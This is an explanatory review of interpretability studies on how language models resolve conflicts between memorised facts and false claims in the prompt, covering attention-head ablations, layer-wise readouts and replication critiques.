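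The frequency effect also complicates any measurement of depth. A researcher who keeps only the prompts where the model still gives the right answer, such as "Warsaw", after the false sentence will end up with too many famous countries. The model might settle on the answers for those countries in early layers even without a false sentence.

### What rescaling one head changed

To find the parts of the model that favour each city, Yu and colleagues measured how much each attention head directly raises one city's score over the other's. If $a_h$ is what head $h$ adds at the final position, and $u$ is the vector that the output matrix uses to score a token, then

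$$\Delta_h=(u_{\text{London}}-u_{\text{Warsaw}})\cdot a_h$$

A positive value favours "London" and a negative value favours "Warsaw". One "memory head" and one "in-context head" were selected in each of three models using 200 prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the memory head was in layer 15 and the in-context head in layer 19.

They then multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, which reverses its direction and reduces it to 70% of its usual strength. Across all the prompts, the share of in-context answers rose from 26% to 86%, and that of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head had much less effect, raising memorised answers only to 50%. Strengthening the in-context head raised in-context answers by about 12 percentage points.

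The change to the memory head also altered how the model worded its answers, so the model may not have switched to "London" simply because the head no longer supplied "Warsaw". Before the change, 7,961 outputs began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is". Afterwards 57,440 did, or about 84% of all outputs, and 92% of those named the in-context city. Outputs with this wording therefore account for nearly all of the in-context answers.

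Once the model has written "The capital of Poland is", it has repeated the start of the opening sentence word for word, and "London" is the obvious way to finish it. Jang and colleagues found that the last few words before an answer can decide whether a small model retrieves a fact. Rescaling the head may therefore have made the model copy the sentence, rather than weakened its memory of Warsaw. Yu and colleagues raise a similar possibility and leave it for further experiments.

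The memory head also seems to deal with geography rather than truth. When the team decoded the directions the head can write into the residual stream, many of the top tokens were place names and nationalities, such as "Italy", "Brazil" and "Greek". The same rescaling failed on COUNTERFACT, a dataset of facts from many domains. It lowered the shares of both memorised and in-context answers, so more outputs were neither.

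### Both answers rise, and one pulls ahead

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 COUNTERFACT prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" to track the memorised answer ("Apple") and the in-context answer ("Google") layer by layer. In the 12-layer GPT-2 small, the in-context answer beat the memorised one 96% of the time.

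In the early layers, the memorised answer scores highest at the subject, "iPhone", and the in-context answer scores highest at the word "Google" in the first sentence. At the final position, the logits of both answers start below 1 and rise through the layers to around 15. Their averages stay close until about the fifth layer, after which the in-context answer's is higher, by a gradually growing margin.

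The memorised answer therefore loses without its score ever falling. Under softmax, only the difference between two scores $z$ determines how their probabilities compare:

$$\frac{p(\text{Google})}{p(\text{Apple})}=e^{\,z_{\text{Google}}-z_{\text{Apple}}}$$

In GPT-2 small, the in-context answer wins mainly because attention raises its score more than the memorised answer's, not because the model suppresses the memorised one. Feed-forward blocks also add to its lead, but less. For example, if the score for the in-context answer "Google" rises from 3 to 15 while the score for the memorised answer "Apple" rises from 2 to 13, "Google" goes from being 2.7 times as probable as "Apple" to 7.4 times, even though both scores have risen.

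Suppression also plays a part when the memorised answer wins. Two heads, in layers 10 and 11 (counting from 0, so layer 11 is the last), account for about 70% of the attention output that works against the in-context answer. They attend mainly to "Google" and lower its score, rather than attending to "iPhone" and promoting "Apple" as one would expect. When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of prompts on which the memorised answer won fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they multiplied the attention from the final position to "Google" by five in these heads, that share rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

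Earlier work had found that the same two heads suppress copying in general, so their effect here doesn't show that they favor true answers. Lv and colleagues also found heads in layers 10 and 11 of GPT-2 small that lower the score of a country's name. Heads that lower the score of words already in the text would help "Apple" here only because the text contains the wrong company. After "iPhone was developed by Apple", they might lower the score of "Apple".

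### What a replication found

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced most of the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, but found that the original prompts didn't match their description. Ortu and colleagues reported using only facts that the model gave correctly without the false sentence, but the right answer was GPT-2 small's top prediction for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small would therefore have missed the right answer on almost half of its prompts even without the false sentence, so the 96% probably overstates how easily a false sentence displaces a known fact.

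The replication team built new sets of prompts that each model did answer correctly. On these prompts, the attention findings held, but the claim about where the memorised answer is readable did not fully hold. In Pythia-6.9B, the true answer scored higher at words such as "was developed by" in the first sentence than at the subject.

The work also extends to Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model in which individual heads had much less distinct roles. One head in layer 27 contributed strongly to the in-context answer, but support for the memorised answer was spread across many heads. Editing two or three heads is therefore less likely to reverse the outcome in this model.

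The topic of the prompts also mattered. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about cars or computers. In some topics the subject contains the answer, as in "Apple A5 is developed by", so a head that copies from the subject could produce the right company without using a stored fact. Strengthening the two heads in GPT-2 small did not work on topics that were rare in the dataset.

Repeating the sentence exactly gives the in-context answer a large advantage. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:", the in-context answer's score dropped markedly. So these experiments partly measure how well a model completes a sentence it has just seen, rather than whether it treats the claim as true.

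Jin and colleagues also varied the form of the false claim, using GPT-3.5 to rewrite the single sentence as a longer document. These are the shares of memorised answers:

| Model | False claim in one sentence | False claim in a document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% | 43.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.3% | 95.5% |

Llama-2-7B gave the memorised capital for about half the countries in one format and for nearly all in the other. The measured rate at which context overrides memory therefore applies only to the wording used to measure it.

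### The false sentence helps both answers

Jin and colleagues took GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and blocked attention from the final position to different parts of a prompt such as "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:". The relation in the question mattered most in the early-to-middle layers, followed by the question's subject, which is the same order Geva and colleagues found for prompts without a conflict. The false sentence mattered only in the middle-to-late layers.

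When the model answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" in the false sentence made "Paris" more probable, but blocking attention to "France" in the same sentence made "Paris" less probable. The model was using that mention of France to recall the true capital, so the false sentence also supported the right answer.

The attention outputs that decoded to the final answer were mainly in layers 24 to 48, whichever city the model gave, so recall and copying take place in roughly the same half of the model. Jin and colleagues place the conflict at the point where the two streams of information merge, which doesn't require the model to have settled on "Paris" first.

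They also added a true sentence before the false one, so that the prompt stated both "Paris" and "Rome" as the capital. GPT-2 XL then chose "Paris" 97.6% of the time, but the blocking experiment indicated that it now copied the city from the true sentence instead of extracting it from "France". Recall from memory may still have put "Paris" ahead, because copying would raise the scores of both cities while recall would raise only that of "Paris".

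To control which answer the model gives, Jin and colleagues removed attention heads entirely. They chose the heads by replacing each one's output, one at a time, with its output on a similar prompt that had an unknown-word token in place of the false capital, and measuring how the balance between the two answers changed. Across eight models, the largest of them Llama-2-13B, removing the heads that promoted the in-context answer raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing the heads that promoted the memorised answer raised the average share of in-context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

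Heads chosen using the capitals task also worked for official languages, countries and continents, although often less well. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorised answers reached 97.9% for capitals but only 53.1% for continents. These tasks are all about geography, so although Jin and colleagues describe the heads as universal, the result is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that their memory head failed on more varied facts.

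### False examples and accuracy that peaks too early

While a false sentence about Poland contradicts one fact, false examples contradict the task itself, for instance by labelling positive film reviews "negative" before asking about a new review. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) compared correct and incorrect examples, mainly on classification tasks, by decoding predictions from intermediate layers.

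Correct and incorrect examples led to similar predictions in the early layers. The two accuracy curves diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which accuracy with incorrect examples kept falling. Curth and colleagues summarise the result as accuracy peaking at intermediate layers and then declining. *In-Context Fixation* reports a similar late loss of accuracy for misleading labels.

A drop in accuracy between layers is better evidence of a reversal than a comparison of average scores. If accuracy falls from 70% at a middle layer to 50% at the last one, then for at least 20 questions in every 100, the right answer ranked first at the middle layer but not at the last.

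Halawi and colleagues trace the decline partly to "false induction heads" in late layers. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what followed it. False induction heads attend to the earlier examples and copy their wrong labels. Removing these heads reduced the loss of accuracy in late layers, so they are part of its cause.

It is less clear that the model had settled on the right answer before these heads acted. Suppose every example swaps "positive" and "negative". A model that follows the new rule might first work out that a review is positive and then convert that to "negative". A readout from the middle layers would match the usual label, but only as a step towards the final answer, much as "Poland" comes before "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium. Removing the heads that copy labels would then restore the usual label by preventing the model from applying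 the rule.

The tasks also differ from factual recall. A review contains the evidence for its label, and the examples repeat the same few labels many times. A statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" gives the false answer once, and the model has to retrieve the true one from its weights.

### Does the true capital lead first?

If a model always recalled the truth first and then let the context overrule it, heads favouring the memorised answer should generally act in earlier layers than heads favouring the in-context answer. The heads that these studies single out don't follow that order:

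| Model | Total layers | Layers of heads favouring the in-context answer | Layers of heads favouring the memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 35 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 7, 9, 10 | 10, 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 27 | 28, 31 |

The first three rows come from Yu and colleagues, the fourth from Ortu and colleagues, and the last from Dotsinski and colleagues. Only Pythia-1.4B fits the account in which the true answer leads first. In GPT-2 small the order is closer to the reverse, since the in-context answer leads and the last two layers then work against it.

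The table is only a rough test. It covers heads that change the two scores directly, so it would miss an earlier head that brings "Poland" to the final position, which lets a later block produce "Warsaw". The prompts also differ between studies. Still, these layers are hard to reconcile with a fixed sequence in which the model first recalls the answer and then overrides it.

The average scores in GPT-2 small don't show an early lead for the memorised answer either, but averaging could hide one. If "Apple" led at layer 4 on half of the prompts and "Google" led by the same margin on the other half, their average scores at that layer would be equal. Measuring how often the memorised answer leads early and is then overtaken requires tracing each prompt separately, using only facts the model gets right without the false sentence.

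Even a trace in which "Warsaw" ranks first at layer 15 and "London" at layer 20 would show only that the memorised answer was readable. Interventions on other prompts have shown that a readable answer does not always control the output. Blocking the final position from attending to "Poland" and "London" from layer 16 onward would test whether this one does. If the model then answered "Warsaw", the state at layer 15 was enough to produce that answer, and it would be fair to call the later change an override. If it answered "London", the information behind that answer had already passed to other positions when "Warsaw" ranked first.

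### Passages altered to be false

The conflicts so far involve short, artificial prompts. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used longer passages with 6,557 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents. To make a false passage, they had a language model replace every mention of the right answer with a wrong one. They also tested passages taken from unrelated questions. These are the accuracies of four of their six models:

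| Model | No passage | True passage | False passage | Unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 90.6% | 40.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8% | 88.8% | 35.8% | 57.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 83.3% | 34.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5% | 81.5% | 30.1% | 29.3% |

An unrelated passage hardly changed Gemma's accuracy, but a false one lowered it by 34 points, so the false content caused most of the drop. In Qwen 2.5 3B, both kinds of passage lowered accuracy by about the same amount. A fall in accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a model adopted the false answer.

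Liu and colleagues also tried to tell good passages from bad ones using the model's internal states. Their measure combines two scores:

$$\Psi=\text{ECS}-\lambda\,\text{PKS}$$

The external context score (ECS) is the similarity between the final state of each output token and the passage tokens that received the most attention. The parametric knowledge score (PKS) measures how much the feed-forward blocks change the logit-lens readout. The constant $\lambda$ puts the two scores on the same scale. For the same question, $\Psi$ was higher with the true passage than with the false one in 79% of cases, averaged over four models.

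Asking the models how confident they were worked far worse. They gave the true passage the higher score only about 20% of the time. The other 80% counts ties as well as cases where the false passage scored higher, and ties are likely when a model picks a round number between 0 and 100.

The comparison requires both a true and a false passage for each question, so it doesn't show that $\Psi$ could flag a single false passage in ordinary use. The name of the second score may also overstate what it measures, because a feed-forward block can change the readout while processing a word from the passage, without retrieving anything from memory.

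This conflict differs slightly from the one between Warsaw and London. Liu and colleagues included questions that the model couldn't answer unaided, so in many cases there was no memorised answer for the passage to contradict. They also averaged both scores over all layers, so the measure can help show whether a passage affected an answer, but not at which layer the model settled on one. In the examples they plotted by layer, the context score varied little with depth, while the feed-forward score was higher in later layers.

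### A wrong answer already in the text

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, studied what happens after the wrong answer has already been given. One prompt reads "In the US, an ambulance responds to a medical emergency. Dial:". He appended either the right answer, "911", or a wrong one, "999", and decoded the state at the last position of the extended text. At each layer he calculated the right answer's share of the probability that the two answers have between them:

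$$\kappa=\frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{right})+p(\text{wrong})}$$

After a wrong answer, the average share over 300 prompts fell to 0.08 in both models, at 85% of the depth in Llama-2-13B and 91% in Mistral 7B. Marín calls this active suppression and concludes that the models retrieve the right answer and then push their states away from it.

The results after right answers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the readout leaned towards whichever answer the text already contained. It gave "911" between 77% and 90% of the pair's probability when "911" had just appeared, and gave "999" about 92% when "999" had. A model could do this without knowing anything about emergency numbers, and Marín himself notes that the larger models reinforce the token they are processing, even when it is wrong.

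The position where the ratio is measured also matters. After "Dial: 999", the model is predicting what comes after the number. Most continuations contain neither answer, so the ratio may compare two very small probabilities. In the Poland prompt, by contrast, the model has read a false statement but hasn't yet answered. Marín acknowledges that his experiment shows how models process an answer, not how they choose one.

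Some of the reported figures also raise doubts about the measurements. Before the first layer, the shifts that "911" and "999" cause in the state have a reported cosine similarity of 1.00, although the two answers should have clearly different vectors there. The measured position may therefore not always have held the token that distinguished them. In Qwen2 1.5B, every measure was at chance, which Marín takes as evidence that the effect appears only above about 1.6 billion parameters. A technical problem or a difference between model families could explain the result equally well, because his classifier had only one usable layer in that model, and the models just above and just below the proposed threshold come from different families.

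### When "London" is the right response

Calling "London" an error assumes that the model should ignore the first sentence. In a novel where Poland's capital has moved to London, that sentence is a premise, and the answer should be consistent with it. Context may also correct outdated knowledge, for example if a country has changed its capital since the model was trained. Yu and colleagues note that a user may want new information to replace an old fact, but that a false claim planted in a prompt should have no effect.

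The wording of the experiments leaves the intended response unclear, because "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google" can reasonably be read as a request to treat the claim as true. Dotsinski and colleagues therefore tried openings such as "Fact Check" and "Verify" with GPT-2 small. They expected the opening to matter little if the model was simply repeating the earlier sentence. They report that changing it markedly lowered the in-context answer's score, so repetition alone doesn't explain the outcome.

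Telling an older model to answer from memory doesn't always help. When Jin and colleagues tried this, the share of memorised answers fell from 59.2% to 12.5% in GPT-2 XL and from 46.3% to 36.0% in Llama-2-7B. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions, so these results may not apply to current assistants. In an experiment on depth, the prompt needs to make clear whether the statement is a claim to check or a premise to accept, because a change from "Warsaw" to "London" in the late layers is a mistake in the first case and correct in the second.
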